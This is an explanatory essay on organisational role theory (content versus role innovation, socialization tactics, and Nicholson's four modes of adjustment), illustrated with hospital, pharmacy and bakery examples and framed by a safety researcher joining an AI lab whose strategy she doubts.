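# Content Innovation, Role Innovation and Work Role Transitions: What Newcomers Change, and What an AI Safety Hire Who Doubts the Lab's Strategy Would Need to Change

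## What is a work role, and what happens when someone enters one?

People who take up a new job may do it as their predecessors did, find new methods for it, or try to give it a different purpose. Since the 1960s, organisational psychologists have studied how people and their new jobs change each other. Their theories are relevant to a problem some people in artificial intelligence now face. Suppose a researcher joins a company that builds some of the most capable AI models. She wants to make the models safer, but doubts that the company should build them so quickly or under the safety conditions it has chosen. Her manager gives her a team and some technical problems to solve. What could she change from that position?

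Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is a real example. *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why he was leaving a grantmaker after almost seven years to help write the specification of the character and conduct of Anthropic's Claude models. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that this kind of technology would destroy humanity's future. He also thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not yet let any company try. But he did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. He thought the company probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he wanted to be, and that working there might be the best way for him to help.

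Safety staff at a leading AI developer study how its models could cause serious harm, test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and look for better ways to train and monitor them. Carlsmith lists other work at Anthropic that might interest him, including threat modelling (working out the ways a model could do damage), safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and automating alignment research (research on getting models to pursue what people intend).

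### Taking a role and making it

A work role is the behaviour and purposes that other people expect of whoever holds a position. The word probably comes from the theatre, where actors received their parts on a roll of paper (van Vuuren, 2017, *Roles*). Social scientists took up the comparison in the 1930s and have used the word loosely since. In his encyclopedia entry *Role Theory*, Biddle complains that some writers use it to mean a social position, others the behaviour typical of people in that position, and others the expectations that people share about that behaviour. Expectations matter most to a newcomer because they exist before she arrives, and she would have to change them if she wanted the next person in the job to do it differently.

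Some expectations are explicit and others tacit, as Bailey and Yost note in *Role Theory: Foundations, Extensions, and Applications*. A safety researcher's job description might include evaluating new models before release, but she will probably have to learn from her colleagues' reactions whether her manager also expects her to argue for a delay when the results look bad. Her colleagues may also disagree with one another. Sociologists call it role conflict when powerful people hold opposing expectations for the same person, and van Vuuren uses the term for positions that require both innovation and reliability, so that one person has to take risks and avoid them. A researcher whose managers want a thorough evaluation but also want to keep the release date faces a similar conflict.

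Sociologists disagree about how much of a role exists before anyone steps into it. Functionalists, who followed Talcott Parsons, thought nearly all of it did. On their account, roles persist because they serve the larger system. People already in the system teach the roles to newcomers, who conform either because others reward and punish them or because they come to accept the norms as their own. Critics answered that norms often clash and that people also act from private belief or interest. Interactionists went further and denied that roles come with a finished script. In their view, people work out what a role requires by dealing with each other. Biddle records the usual complaint that interactionists neglect the structures that constrain what people do.

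The strong interactionist claim goes too far for paid work, where other people write the job description, control the budget and can end the contract. But a job description doesn't fully determine what someone does. Van Vuuren says researchers have observed that people with exactly the same job description end up doing different things. He divides the negotiation of a role into three phases. In role-taking, the newcomer learns what others expect. In role-making, she modifies the role as she carries it out. In routinization, everyone involved commits to the version they have arrived at. (The philosopher George Herbert Mead used "role taking" to mean something else, the ability to see a situation from another person's side.) Routinization can help or hinder someone who wants to change a job, because colleagues will come to expect the changes they like, but if she has made none by the time they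 settle, they will expect her to keep doing the job that way.

Role-making can start before the first day of work. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would get the company's approval for any public writing specifically about his work there, and could otherwise write freely, including about AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He added that if he could not do roughly the writing he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

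Most role-making is more modest than this and involves no negotiation. Bailey and Yost describe a director who cares more about mentoring than about planning and monitoring, and gradually turns the job into one of mentoring. Wrzesniewski and Dutton (2001), in *Crafting a Job*, coined the term "job crafting" for changes that employees make to their tasks, their dealings with other people, or how they think about the work. They propose that employees do this to gain some control, think well of themselves and feel connected to others. Employees should see more room for it, they argue, when their tasks depend little on other people's and managers do not watch closely. By that reasoning, a safety researcher with a long project of her own has more room than one whose evaluation has to be ready before a product team can release a model, though the second researcher works much closer to the decisions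 she doubts.

### Means and ends

The means of a role are the knowledge, tasks and methods that its holder uses. The ends are the purposes that the role serves. In hospital cleaning, the means are mopping, dusting and a sensible order for the rooms, and the end, as the hospital sees it, is a clean ward. A cleaner who finds a faster way to clean a floor has changed the means but not the end.

Some cleaners go beyond this. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *You 2.0*, Wrzesniewski described a group of hospital cleaners whose job description involved no interaction with patients, visitors, nurses or doctors, but who regularly did things for and with all of them. Nobody had asked them to, and their supervisors often did not notice. Wrzesniewski and Dutton argue that cleaners who join in the care of patients can see their work as healing people and themselves as healers. Healing then becomes the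 end they work toward, and it helps them decide which tasks are worth doing.

Wrzesniewski and Dutton do not believe in an "objective" job apart from what people make of it, so they hold that these cleaners changed the job itself, along with its meaning and their own identities. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of roles as other people's expectations. By that definition, a purpose that a cleaner holds privately can guide much of what she does, but it becomes part of her role only once others expect it of her. A supervisor who never notices the extra work will go on expecting only clean floors, from her and from the next cleaner. But if the nurses come to rely on her to sit with anxious patients, the role has begun to change, at least for them.

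The doubting safety researcher could end up in the same position as the unnoticed cleaner. She may think her job is to find reasons for the company to slow down, while everyone around her thinks it is to get models ready for release. Her view might well affect which experiments she runs, but it gives her no say over the release.

In their working paper *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (1977), John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also based their account of how newcomers respond to a role on the distinction between means and ends.

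### Learning the job, and changing the people who teach it

Socialization is how a newcomer learns an organisation's norms, tasks and expectations. In *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management* (1968), Schein recalled that he had studied civilian and military prisoners of the Communists during the Korean War, and thought he saw parallels between their indoctrination and what some American corporations did with new graduates. He then followed several groups of business school graduates into their early careers. Most socialization is much more mundane than indoctrination. People learn whom to ask, which meetings matter and what their colleagues regard as good work.

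Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, dates socialization from the first contact between a person and an organisation, often a recruiting interview. Candidates begin to form expectations then and may already pick up some of the attitudes of the people they meet. After they join, they try to make sense of what they see, though the clues may be hidden or contradictory. Experience also unsettles some of the assumptions they brought with them, which Schein called "unfreezing". They learn how quickly people in the organisation usually advance and begin to measure themselves against that.

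People keep learning a job for as long as they hold it, but Van Maanen and Schein thought socialization was most intense around the time someone crosses a boundary. A person crosses one by joining an organisation, by changing function, as when an engineer moves from product work to a safety team, or by changing rank, as when a researcher becomes a manager. Her old habits may not work in the new role, and she does not yet know what her new colleagues will approve of. This makes her anxious, and to become less anxious she has to make sense of the place. The people best able to help are those who already work there, so she depends most on other people's account of the job when she is most likely to notice what is odd about it.

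Epstein herself proposes that a newcomer who knows exactly what others expect, and can easily provide it, feels too little of this anxiety to try anything new. One who feels too much is also less able to innovate. Between these extremes, people feel secure enough to take risks. The idea is plausible, but she allows that the right amount differs from person to person, so it is difficult to predict which newcomers will have it.

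Carlsmith expected some of this pressure. He wrote that a company can be an echo chamber and that people readily absorb the views around them, and he planned to stay in touch with people who saw AI differently. A commenter under his essay recalled an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing probably distorts judgement more than owning shares in the company. Yet Carlsmith would not promise in advance that nothing he learned would move him closer to his new colleagues' opinions. That seems right, and it shows why socialization is hard to guard against. Someone whose views have drifted towards her colleagues' may have given in to pressure or may have seen good evidence that outsiders lack, and she cannot easily tell which.

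Newcomers also influence the organizations they join. Van Maanen, whom Epstein quotes, called socialization a "matching and melding of individual and organizational pursuits". Newcomers know things that the people they join do not, and *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge* describes a general belief among scholars that groups can gain from this. Employers often hire people for this knowledge. Carlsmith, for instance, hoped to help Anthropic with the problems of specifying the character of models with greater-than-human abilities. But a newcomer who has a lot of influence over the subject she was hired for may still have very little over the plan her work serves.

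Managers affect this transition by how they bring people in. Van Maanen and Schein described managers' choices as pairs of opposing tactics, and six pairs became standard in later research: collective or individual, formal or informal, sequential or random, fixed or variable, serial or disjunctive, and investiture or divestiture. Researchers later grouped the first tactic in each pair as institutionalized socialization and the second as individualized socialization.

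Institutionalized socialization is a structured induction that newcomers go through together. An AI company that favoured it might start its safety hires in groups, give them a month's course before they touched any live project, tell them when each stage would end, and assign each of them an experienced researcher to learn from. Individualized socialization puts each newcomer straight to work and leaves her to find her own way, perhaps in a job nobody has held before. These are the two ends of a range. As Epstein points out, no organisation uses any one tactic in isolation, and a company might well run a formal course for a single recruit.

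Individualized socialization does not necessarily give a newcomer more freedom. Epstein, following Van Maanen and Schein, argues that a person who learns a job alone and informally depends heavily on whoever happens to teach her, and tends to become as innovative or as cautious as they are. A safety researcher who had no induction at all could still learn her job entirely from people who have never questioned the company's plan.

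## What is the difference between content innovation and role innovation?

A content innovator changes the knowledge or methods of a role but accepts its purpose, while a role innovator changes the purpose itself. Someone who accepts the knowledge, methods and purpose unchanged gives what Van Maanen and Schein called a custodial response. Schein had these three categories by 1970. Earlier in his career, he worked on the slightly different problem of how much of an organisation's way of life a newcomer has to accept.

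### Pivotal norms

Schein described three possible outcomes of socialization in 1964 (the date Epstein gives): conformity, rebellion and creative individualism. A conformist accepts all of the organisation's norms, and a rebel rejects all of them. A creative individualist accepts only the pivotal norms, which are the ones the organisation absolutely needs, and otherwise keeps some of her own.

In a hospital pharmacy, the rule that a pharmacist checks every medicine before it leaves is surely pivotal, but the custom of taking complaints to the longest-serving member of staff probably isn't. A creative individualist could ignore that custom and still be good at her job.

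Schein's 1968 article on the socialization of managers pointed out that overconformity has dangers of its own, according to a summary in MIT Sloan Management Review. One reason, in Epstein's account, is that conformists accept the existing way of working and so do not innovate. Rebels are too busy fighting the system to create anything, so she counts creative individualism as the only innovative outcome of the three.

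In an afterword some twenty years later, Schein considered whether companies should encourage diversity or loyalty, a question on which experts disagreed. He advised accepting the existing culture and making the best of it. That is sensible for someone who dislikes a few local customs, but it does little to help someone who thinks a pivotal norm is wrong.

None of the three outcomes describes that person. Suppose a safety researcher likes her colleagues, keeps their hours and follows their security rules, and rejects only the assumption that the company should build its next model on the current schedule. She rejects too little to be a rebel, and if the schedule is pivotal, she is not a creative individualist either.

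It may also be hard to tell which norms are pivotal. Managers can disagree about it, and a newcomer may find out only by breaking one. The pivotal norms are also not the same as the organisation's purposes. The pharmacy could not do without the pharmacist's check, which is a method, but it could probably stop training students, which is one of its purposes. So a newcomer who accepts every pivotal norm may still be able to change some purposes, but she has to leave some methods alone.

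### Three careers in the professions

Schein's *Occupational Socialization in the Professions* (1970; published in a journal in 1971) separated custodial, content-innovating and role-innovating careers. Schein wrote that the custodial career involves "total acceptance on the part of the practitioner of the currently existing norms" of the profession. The practitioner also accepts the profession's current level of knowledge and skill, and is content to use his training in a traditional role.

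This custodian works hard to maintain the profession's norms, and he may well keep its standards from slipping. He accepts its licensing procedures and wants strong associations under elected colleagues.

He accepts two things, though, and another practitioner could accept one without the other. A surgeon who invents a safer way to close a wound is a content innovator, because she is dissatisfied with what surgeons know but accepts what surgery is for. A doctor who decides that her job is to keep a neighbourhood healthy, and who spends her mornings getting landlords to repair damp flats instead of seeing patients, is attempting role innovation. She will probably have a harder time than the surgeon, because the training, fees and licences that the custodian defends assume that doctors treat the people who come to them.

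Professionals also bring norms with them from outside the workplace. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Schein reported seeing a version of this at his own business school. Senior executives on its courses consistently opposed government intervention in business, while the faculty favoured it. On many subjects, students' attitudes shifted from those of business towards those of the faculty. A graduate could therefore start work with firm ideas, learned from the faculty, about what a company is for.

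Whether a newcomer is "custodial" therefore depends on whose view of the job is used. For example, a hospital might judge its pharmacists by how fast they dispense. A new pharmacist holds up doubtful prescriptions until she has spoken to the doctor, because she was trained to. She is custodial by her profession's standards, but she is also trying to change what her employer thinks the job is for.

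Van Maanen and Schein applied the three responses to people in organisations generally, not only to professionals. Role innovation is in one way easier outside the professions, because a manager can sometimes redefine a job by agreeing to a new job description, while nobody can redefine medicine alone. But the manager can also refuse, and the employee may have no licence or professional association to support her.

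### How induction might affect the response

Van Maanen and Schein also predicted how an employer's socialization tactics would affect a newcomer's response. Epstein reviewed each prediction before testing them at a computer firm. Her list of tactics includes a seventh pair, tournament and contest, beyond the six that became standard. Under tournament tactics, a single failure can end someone's chances of promotion, while under contest tactics people with similar records get the same chance each time.

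| Tactics that should discourage innovation | Opposite tactics | Likely response to the opposite tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Collective: newcomers learn as a group | Individual | Depends on who teaches them |
| Formal: newcomers learn apart from regular staff | Informal | Depends on who teaches them |
| Sequential: known stages lead to the role | Random | Innovation |
| Variable: nobody knows when the next stage will come | Fixed | Innovation |
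| Tournament: one failure counts for good | Contest | Innovation |
| Serial: an experienced role model grooms the newcomer | Disjunctive | Innovation |
| Divestiture: the employer tries to change the newcomer's identity | Investiture | Innovation |

Some of these predictions are about imitation. A newcomer with a predecessor can plan her future by copying him, while one without a predecessor has to work out more of it herself. Other predictions are about fear. People who don't know when they will be promoted depend on whoever decides it, and Epstein expects them to conform to relieve their anxiety. People in a tournament avoid risks because a mistake would be too damaging.

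Epstein says that collective tactics, in which newcomers learn together, may lead them to develop solidarity with each other and resist the organisation more strongly. She still expects little innovation from them, because the group constrains its members. But if the members came to reject the purpose of their jobs, they would presumably be harder to ignore than one person with the same objection.

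Epstein divides responses only into innovative and non-innovative, so her version of the predictions does not show which tactics favour new methods and which favour new purposes, though there is reason to expect a difference. A contest rewards good performance by a standard set beforehand, so it should encourage new methods more than new purposes. A formal group course can give everyone the same idea of what the job is for and still leave them free to improve how they do it, especially if no predecessor is there to show them the old way. A new purpose seems more likely to come from someone who learns the job alone, has no predecessor to learn from, and has an employer who values the convictions she brought with her.

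Two of the theory's predictions don't fit the anxiety explanation. Fixed timetables make people less anxious because they know when to expect their next move. Epstein argues elsewhere that people with almost no anxiety conform, yet the theory predicts that fixed timetables lead to innovation. Investiture should also be reassuring, because the employer accepts the newcomer as she is and makes no unreasonable demands while she settles in. The theory links investiture to innovation on the grounds that an employer who accepts people's differences puts fewer constraints on them.

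In 1986 Gareth Jones reversed both predictions. He grouped fixed timetables and investiture with the collective, formal, sequential and serial tactics because he thought all six reduce newcomers' uncertainty and so make them more willing to accept the job as they find it. The later division into institutionalized and individualized socialization follows his grouping.

Jones's version is more consistent, but it is not obviously right about investiture. The effect of affirming a newcomer's identity depends largely on whom the employer has hired. It will change nothing if she already agrees with everyone, but it could give her the confidence to question the job if the employer chose her for her unusual convictions.

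Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs, using revised measures of investiture and role innovation. Graduates who described more institutionalized tactics reported less role innovation, both attempted and actual. This fits Jones's grouping, but the finding is for the six tactics combined, so it doesn't show what fixed timetables or investiture do on their own. The meaning of "role innovation" also varies between studies. West (1987), in *Role innovation in the world of work*, uses it for any significant new behaviour that someone introduces into a role, which would include a better way to mop a floor. Questionnaires can fail to separate new methods from new purposes.

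### Every purpose is also a means

A hospital pharmacist checks prescriptions to catch errors, so that patients get the right medicines and recover. The hospital helps them recover so that people in the city live longer and better lives. Each end in this chain is a means to the next.

If the purpose of her job is the last one in the chain, keeping the city healthy, she can hardly ever be a role innovator, because almost anything she might sensibly propose is a new way to do that. If the purpose is the one just above her immediate task, role innovation is common. Suppose she has always recorded the temperature of the medicine refrigerators to satisfy inspectors, and now starts using the record to spot refrigerators about to fail. Nobody would say that she has a new job just because the log has a new purpose.

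The label therefore depends on whether one is describing a task, a role, a department or a whole organisation. Suppose the pharmacist stops dispensing and starts advising doctors on what to prescribe. Her role has a new purpose, but if the pharmacy department exists to make sure the hospital uses medicines safely, it has only changed how it does that. Conversely, a company that buys the hospital to make a profit changes the organisation's purpose, but the pharmacist may go on checking the same prescriptions for the same reasons.

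People who argue over a job often have an interest in describing it at a particular level. An employee who wants to advise doctors will say that this is just a better way to keep patients safe, which everyone already wants. A doctor who dislikes the idea will say that the employee is trying to do a different job. They could both be right, since the doctor is talking about the employee's role and the employee is talking about the hospital.

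Whether a change is a role innovation depends on the purpose of the role, which is the purpose other people expect its holder to serve. This is usually narrower than public health and broader than an accurate temperature log. A role innovation can therefore leave the organisation's purpose unchanged. For example, a safety researcher might turn a job running tests into one deciding which tests a model must pass, while the company still intends to build the same models.

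### Telling the two apart

The most useful test is whether the change alters what counts as doing the job well, which we can check by judging an excellent predecessor by the innovator's standard. If the predecessor still looks good, or merely slow, the innovator has changed the job's methods, which is content innovation. If the predecessor seems to have spent a career on the wrong thing, the innovator has changed the job's purpose, which is role innovation.

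Asking whom the work serves also helps. A job that used to serve patients and now serves the finance department has a new purpose, even if the daily tasks look much the same. But this test can miss a change of purpose, because a job can gain a new purpose while still serving the same people.

The last test is who has to agree to the change. A new method usually needs agreement from the people who will use it or pay for it, while a new purpose needs agreement from whoever sets the job's goals, and often from people whose own work would have to change. This is the weakest of the three tests, because an expensive new method may also need approval from very senior people. The distinction then depends on whether they are agreeing to spend money or to change the purpose of the job.

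Suppose a hospital employs a pharmacist to dispense what doctors prescribe, accurately and on time. She might make any of these changes:

| Change | What counts as good work | Whom it serves | Who must consent | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps medicines with similar names on separate shelves | Accurate, prompt dispensing, as before | Patients, as before | Perhaps her colleagues | Content innovation |
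| Introduces bar-code scanning throughout the pharmacy | Accurate, prompt dispensing, as before | Patients, as before | Managers, for the cost and disruption | Content innovation |
| Joins ward rounds to advise on what to prescribe | Well-chosen treatment | Patients, and doctors more directly | Doctors and managers | Role innovation |
| Telephones patients at home to help them take their medicines properly | Correct use after they leave | The same patients, for longer | Managers, for her time | Role innovation, once others expect it |
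| Takes charge of cutting the hospital's spending on medicines | A lower bill | The hospital's finances | Managers and doctors | Role innovation |
| Looks for medicines that patients no longer need and asks doctors to stop them | Open to dispute | Patients, as before | Doctors | Hard case |

The size and cost of a change are poor guides to whether it is a content innovation or a role innovation. The scanners would cost far more than anything else in the table and disrupt everybody's work for weeks, but they are a content innovation because the pharmacy's goal would still be to get the right medicine to the right patient. Advising on treatment is a role innovation, even though it might begin with one conversation on one ward and cost nothing.

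A new purpose may be worse than the old one. If the pharmacist gets the spending cuts she wants, some patients may receive cheaper medicines that suit them less well, but she would be as much a role innovator as the colleague who telephones patients at home. People who complain that an organisation has too little role innovation usually have a particular new purpose in mind, and they would do better to argue for that purpose.

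The telephone calls show why other people's expectations matter. If the pharmacist makes them in her lunch hour and nobody else knows, she is like the hospital cleaners whose supervisors never noticed their work with patients. Ashforth and Saks measured attempted and actual role innovation separately, and her calls would so far count only as attempted. They would become actual role innovation when ward staff start to rely on them, or when the hospital tells her replacement to make them.

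Stopping unnecessary medicines is hard to classify because the answer depends on what the hospital already expected of its pharmacists. If it expected them to question unsafe prescriptions, a medicine that no longer helps the patient is one more kind of mistake to look for, and she has improved her method. If it expected them only to fill prescriptions correctly, she has taken on a new purpose. A predecessor who correctly dispensed a useless drug for ten years would then have done well by the old standard but badly by hers.

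The doctors' reaction would be some evidence. If they treat her requests like any other query about a dose, they probably see nothing new. If they tell her that deciding what patients need is their job, they think she wants a different role. It seems best to call the change content innovation while she raises these cases as ordinary queries, and role innovation once the hospital judges her by how many unneeded medicines she gets stopped. She might move from one to the other over several years without proposing a new purpose to anyone.

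### Why rebellion is not role innovation

Rebels and role innovators both refuse to accept a job as they find it. In Schein's scheme, a rebel rejects all the organisation's norms, which does not give anyone a new idea of what the job is for. A role innovator needs other people to change what they expect, so she has to keep enough of their norms that they will keep working with her.

Suppose the pharmacist thinks doctors prescribe too many sleeping pills. She stops dispensing them and tells the wards that the pharmacy has run out. For a while, fewer patients take sleeping pills. She has stopped doing part of her job, but her role hasn't changed, because the doctors still think her job is to supply what they order. When they discover what she has done, they will make sure that the next pharmacist supplies the pills.

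Open refusal, however, can help to produce a role innovation. Suppose all the pharmacists announce that they will not dispense sleeping pills for longer than a month unless a doctor gives a reason. If the hospital gives way and puts this in its rules, it will from then on expect pharmacists to judge whether long prescriptions are justified. Epstein overgeneralizes if she means that fighting the system always prevents innovation. People can fight over one norm and keep the others, and they may need to fight if those in charge will not otherwise discuss it.

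While the dispute lasts, it may be impossible to tell which of the two is happening. Managers will be inclined to call the pharmacists rebels, and the pharmacists will say they are defining the job properly. Their intentions matter, but so does whether they propose something others could adopt. A hospital can write "We will check long prescriptions" into a job description as a purpose, but it can't do the same with "We will not do what the doctors tell us."

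Quitting in protest does not change the role by itself either. The employer may rethink the position after someone leaves, or may advertise it again unchanged. The safety researcher who objects only to her company's schedule has an advantage over a rebel, because she shares most of her colleagues' other norms, so they have some reason to listen to her. She still has to persuade the people who set the schedule, and they may never have expected anyone in her job to have a say in it.

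## What did Nicholson's theory of work role transitions add?

Van Maanen and Schein explained a newcomer's response mostly by how her employer brings her in. Nicholson (1984), in *A Theory of Work Role Transitions*, added the job itself and what the newcomer wants from it as causes. He also asked how the job changes her. A pharmacist who accepts her job as she finds it gives a custodial response, but Schein's categories don't show whether she had to change to do the job or already suited it.

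For a long time researchers had mostly studied what organisations do to newcomers. According to Thomas, in *Organisational Socialisation*, they assumed until the end of the 1960s that employers could mould recruits as they liked, and in the 1970s they still treated recruits as essentially passive. She cites Nicholson among those who thought that differences between individuals would not explain what newcomers have in common. That is odd, since his theory treats two individual desires as causes. Ibarra (1999), in *Provisional Selves*, cites him for the view that newcomers and organisations negotiate how each will adapt, which seems closer to his theory.

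### Two outcomes and four modes

Nicholson defines a work role transition as a change in a person's employment status or a major change in what she does in her job. The definition therefore includes someone who stays in the same job while her employer substantially changes her duties.

A transition can have two outcomes: personal development, in which the person's skills, values or identity change to suit the role, and role development, in which the role changes to suit the person. Wang (2014), in *Expatriate Adjustment*, quotes the list of what can change in a role: its objectives, methods, materials and schedule, and the working relationships it depends on. Nicholson also called such changes "role innovation", but he used the term much more broadly than Schein did, so a new rota would count.

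Neither kind of development has to be an improvement. A nurse who becomes a ward manager may learn to read a budget and may also start to see an empty bed mainly as a cost, and both changes are personal development. Personal development can also be hard for others to see. Ibarra studied junior consultants and investment bankers who were moving from technical work to advising clients and had to look credible long before they felt like advisers. An observer in their first month would probably have overestimated how much they had changed.

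Other psychologists had a similar idea at the time. Wang notes that René Dawis and Lloyd Lofquist, also in 1984, distinguished active adjustment, in which people change their surroundings, from reactive adjustment, in which they change themselves. Nicholson treated the two as separate scales, so that a person could do a lot of both or hardly any of either. This gives four modes of adjustment:

| | Little change in the role | Much change in the role |
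|---|---|---|
| Little change in the person | Replication | Determination |
| Much change in the person | Absorption | Exploration |

In replication, a newcomer works much as she did in her last job, or as her predecessor did in this one. In absorption, she changes to fit the job, and in determination, she changes the job to fit her. In exploration, she and the job both change, and a change in one may lead to further change in the other.

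The names of the modes are easy to mix up. Wang interviewed Taiwanese employees on postings to Britain, and the thesis summary describes some of them as adjusting by "replication", with little personal development but a lot of role development. That is "determination" under the definitions Wang quotes later. The boundaries between the modes are also somewhat arbitrary, because people and roles can change by any amount and a researcher has to decide how much change counts as a lot.

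### What the job contributes

Role discretion, the holder's freedom to decide a role's tasks, methods and goals, drives role development. Someone with a lot of discretion has to make decisions that nobody has made for her, and she will tend to make them in ways that suit her. With little discretion, she can't change much, however good her ideas are.

Role novelty, or how much the new role differs from what she has done before, drives personal development. Her existing skills are good enough for a familiar role, so she doesn't have to change, but an unfamiliar one requires her to learn new skills and perhaps a new way of looking at things.

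The four modes follow from these two claims. A role with little discretion and little novelty should lead to replication, because the newcomer has no room to change the job and no need to change herself. Little discretion with high novelty should lead to absorption, high discretion with little novelty to determination, and high discretion with high novelty to exploration.

Suppose a woman has managed one branch of a chain of bakeries for six years. Head office sets the recipes, prices and opening hours. She could leave for any of these jobs:

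| New job | Discretion | Novelty | Predicted mode | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager of another branch of the same chain | Low | Low | Replication | She learns the staff's names and carries on as before |
| Food-safety inspector with a fixed checklist | Low | High | Absorption | She learns some microbiology and starts to see kitchens as places that make people ill |
| Manager of an independent bakery whose owner lives abroad | High | Low | Determination | She changes the suppliers, the shifts and half the menu |
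| First director of a charity that teaches former prisoners to bake | High | High | Exploration | She learns to teach and to raise money, and decides what the course should cover |

Her character and history are the same in each case, so only the jobs can explain the differences. Someone might think she was naturally innovative if they met her at the independent bakery, or strict about rules if they met her as an inspector.

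How novel a job is depends on the person's past experience as well as on the job. The inspector's job is new to her, but it would be familiar to someone who had inspected restaurants in another city. Discretion depends more on the job, though a boss may allow more of it to someone he trusts.

The table's predictions also apply only to her first year or so, because the novelty of a job wears off. After five years she will know the inspector's job as well as she once knew the bakery's and will have little left to learn. At the charity, though, she may keep her discretion and go on changing the job long after she has stopped changing much herself.

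It is plausible that discretion affects the role and novelty affects the person, but each probably affects both. A director new to charity law who spends her evenings reading about it has less time to redesign the course. But her ignorance might also help her change the role, because she doesn't know that everyone else teaches bread before pastry. Discretion might also change her as a person, since someone who has to choose goals for the first time may discover that she cares about things she had never had to think about.

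Another problem is that nobody has held the charity job before, so it isn't clear what she would be changing. Such posts are common. *Transitions into newly created jobs* (1987), which drew on a survey of 2,304 British managers, reports that between 34 and 50 per cent of job moves were into posts with no previous holder. We could measure role development against what the trustees had in mind when they created the post. But if they had nothing very definite in mind, almost anything she does will count as developing the role.

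### What the person contributes

Nicholson thought that desire for control, like discretion, would increase role development, because people who want control over their work will try to reshape the role. Desire for feedback, like novelty, would increase personal development, because people who want feedback will find out where they fall short and try to do better.

If the bakery manager prizes her independence and doesn't much care how others rate her, her desires favour determination. If she cares a great deal how others rate her and doesn't want to run things, they favour absorption. Caring about both favours exploration, and caring about neither favours replication.

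The link between feedback and personal development is less certain than the link between control and role development. Some people ask for feedback because they hope for praise, and take praise as a reason to stay as they are. Feedback can also lead people to change the job rather than themselves. If customers tell the manager that they can't reach the shop before it closes, she needs to keep it open later.

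Another cause in Nicholson's theory is earlier occupational socialization, the lasting effect of the jobs someone has already held. Six years under head office's rules might have taught the manager to wait for instructions. She could then leave the independent bakery almost as she found it, however much freedom its owner gave her. Or those years might have left her longing to choose her own flour. It isn't obvious which to expect without knowing her.

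*Building on the Past*, a study of experienced professionals who joined a research organisation, suggests how earlier jobs affect newcomers. Interviews over the first six months showed that they brought both know-how and an established sense of who they were, and that it mattered how well the know-how fitted the new job. Know-how that fits makes a job less novel, but an old identity can be a separate obstacle. The bakery manager might learn everything an inspector needs to know within a year and still think of herself as a baker.

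The last cause is induction, which is where Van Maanen and Schein's tactics fit into the theory. Divestiture, in which the employer tries to change the newcomer's identity, should increase personal development, while investiture gives her little reason to change. Van Maanen and Schein's prediction about role models becomes a prediction about role development.

Separating personal change from role change affects Van Maanen and Schein's prediction that divestiture discourages innovation. A religious order might completely remake a novice's outlook and then send her abroad to found a school by herself, where she would have to invent most of her job. So an employer who changes people does not always stop them from changing their roles. Whether it does depends on how much discretion they have afterwards, and on whether their new outlook includes a belief that they should leave things as they are.

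### When the person and the job pull apart

The predictions are clearest when the job and the person's desires favour the same mode, but often they don't. Suppose the bakery manager badly wants control but becomes a food-safety inspector. The fixed checklist should keep role development low, while her desire for control should raise it. Because the job is new to her, she should change as a person in either case. The theory therefore predicts absorption if the job has the stronger effect and exploration if her desire does.

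The job will probably have the stronger effect at first, because she can't change a checklist that her superiors have fixed. Her desire for control will show in what she attempts. She may propose a new form, and then another after her supervisor rejects the first. After that she might come to see the point of the checklist, go on resenting it, or leave.

West and Rushton (1989), in *Mismatches in work role transitions*, considered this kind of case among student nurses, whose work gave them little discretion even if they wanted a lot of control. They described personal change, frustration and attempts to innovate. Nicholson's two scales don't include frustration, though it may matter more to the student than anything they do include.

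The opposite mismatch is less painful but just as important for the theory. Suppose the manager doesn't want control, and takes over the independent bakery because it is close to home. The owner rarely answers her messages, so she has a great deal of discretion. She could still ask the staff how the last manager did things and treat the answers as rules, and she would then end up in replication. An employer who wants a job to change therefore can't rely on discretion alone.

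Nicholson later placed adjustment in a longer cycle, which *Making sense of mistakes in managerial careers*, by Blenkinsopp and Zdunczyk, sets out. People prepare for a new job, encounter it, adjust to it and then settle into a stable way of doing it. During adjustment, personal and role development reduce the misfit between the person and the job. But an inspector who can't change the checklist and won't change herself will remain a bad fit.

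Blenkinsopp and Zdunczyk complain that models like this one allow for early trouble but not for lasting trouble, perhaps on the assumption that unhappy people leave. Mid-career managers may feel that they have to stay for a while, since a very short job looks bad on a CV. In their small interview study, managers mostly looked for ways to make staying tolerable. The complaint is a little harsh, because Nicholson also described a negative version of the cycle, which by their own account ends in "failure, fatalism, faking". An inspector who ticks the boxes without believing in them is faking, and her colleagues might well mistake this for absorption.

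### How the theory compares with Schein's distinction

Schein was interested in what a newcomer changes about a job, while Nicholson was interested in how much of it she changes and how much she herself changes. His list of what can change in a role includes both its objectives and its schedule, so a large amount of role development could consist entirely of new methods or could include a new purpose. Determination and exploration can therefore each be content innovation or role innovation.

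The two schemes can be combined, with the bakery manager's possible careers as examples:

| | Custodial response | Content innovation | Role innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Runs her new branch exactly as she ran the old one | Moves the bread slicer closer to the till | Agrees with head office that her job is now to cut waste and not to raise sales, but has altered little else so far |
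| Absorption | Learns to inspect kitchens and follows the checklist | Learns to inspect, and adds photographs to the standard report | Learns to inspect, and gets her office to make advising owners a small part of the job |
| Determination | Takes over a branch whose last manager ignored the company's rules, and restores them all | Replaces the suppliers, shifts and recipes of a bakery that still aims to sell good bread at a profit | Turns the bakery manager's job into one of training apprentices, which she already knows how to do |
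| Exploration | Joins a neglected inspection office, learns the official rules and rebuilds its work around them | Learns to teach, and redesigns a baking course that still leads to the same certificate | Learns how employers recruit, and changes the director's job from running a course to finding work for former prisoners |

Someone can change a job a great deal and still be custodial. For example, a manager who restores neglected rules would probably seem radical to her staff, because she changes nearly everything they do, but she accepts the methods and purpose that the company officially expects.

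A role innovation that changes little else at first will also probably lead to more changes later. If the branch manager's job is now to reduce waste, she will eventually bake less in the afternoons, and then the staff will need different shifts. She may therefore move from replication to determination. The small changes in the table are possible mainly because a new purpose can come before the new methods it requires.

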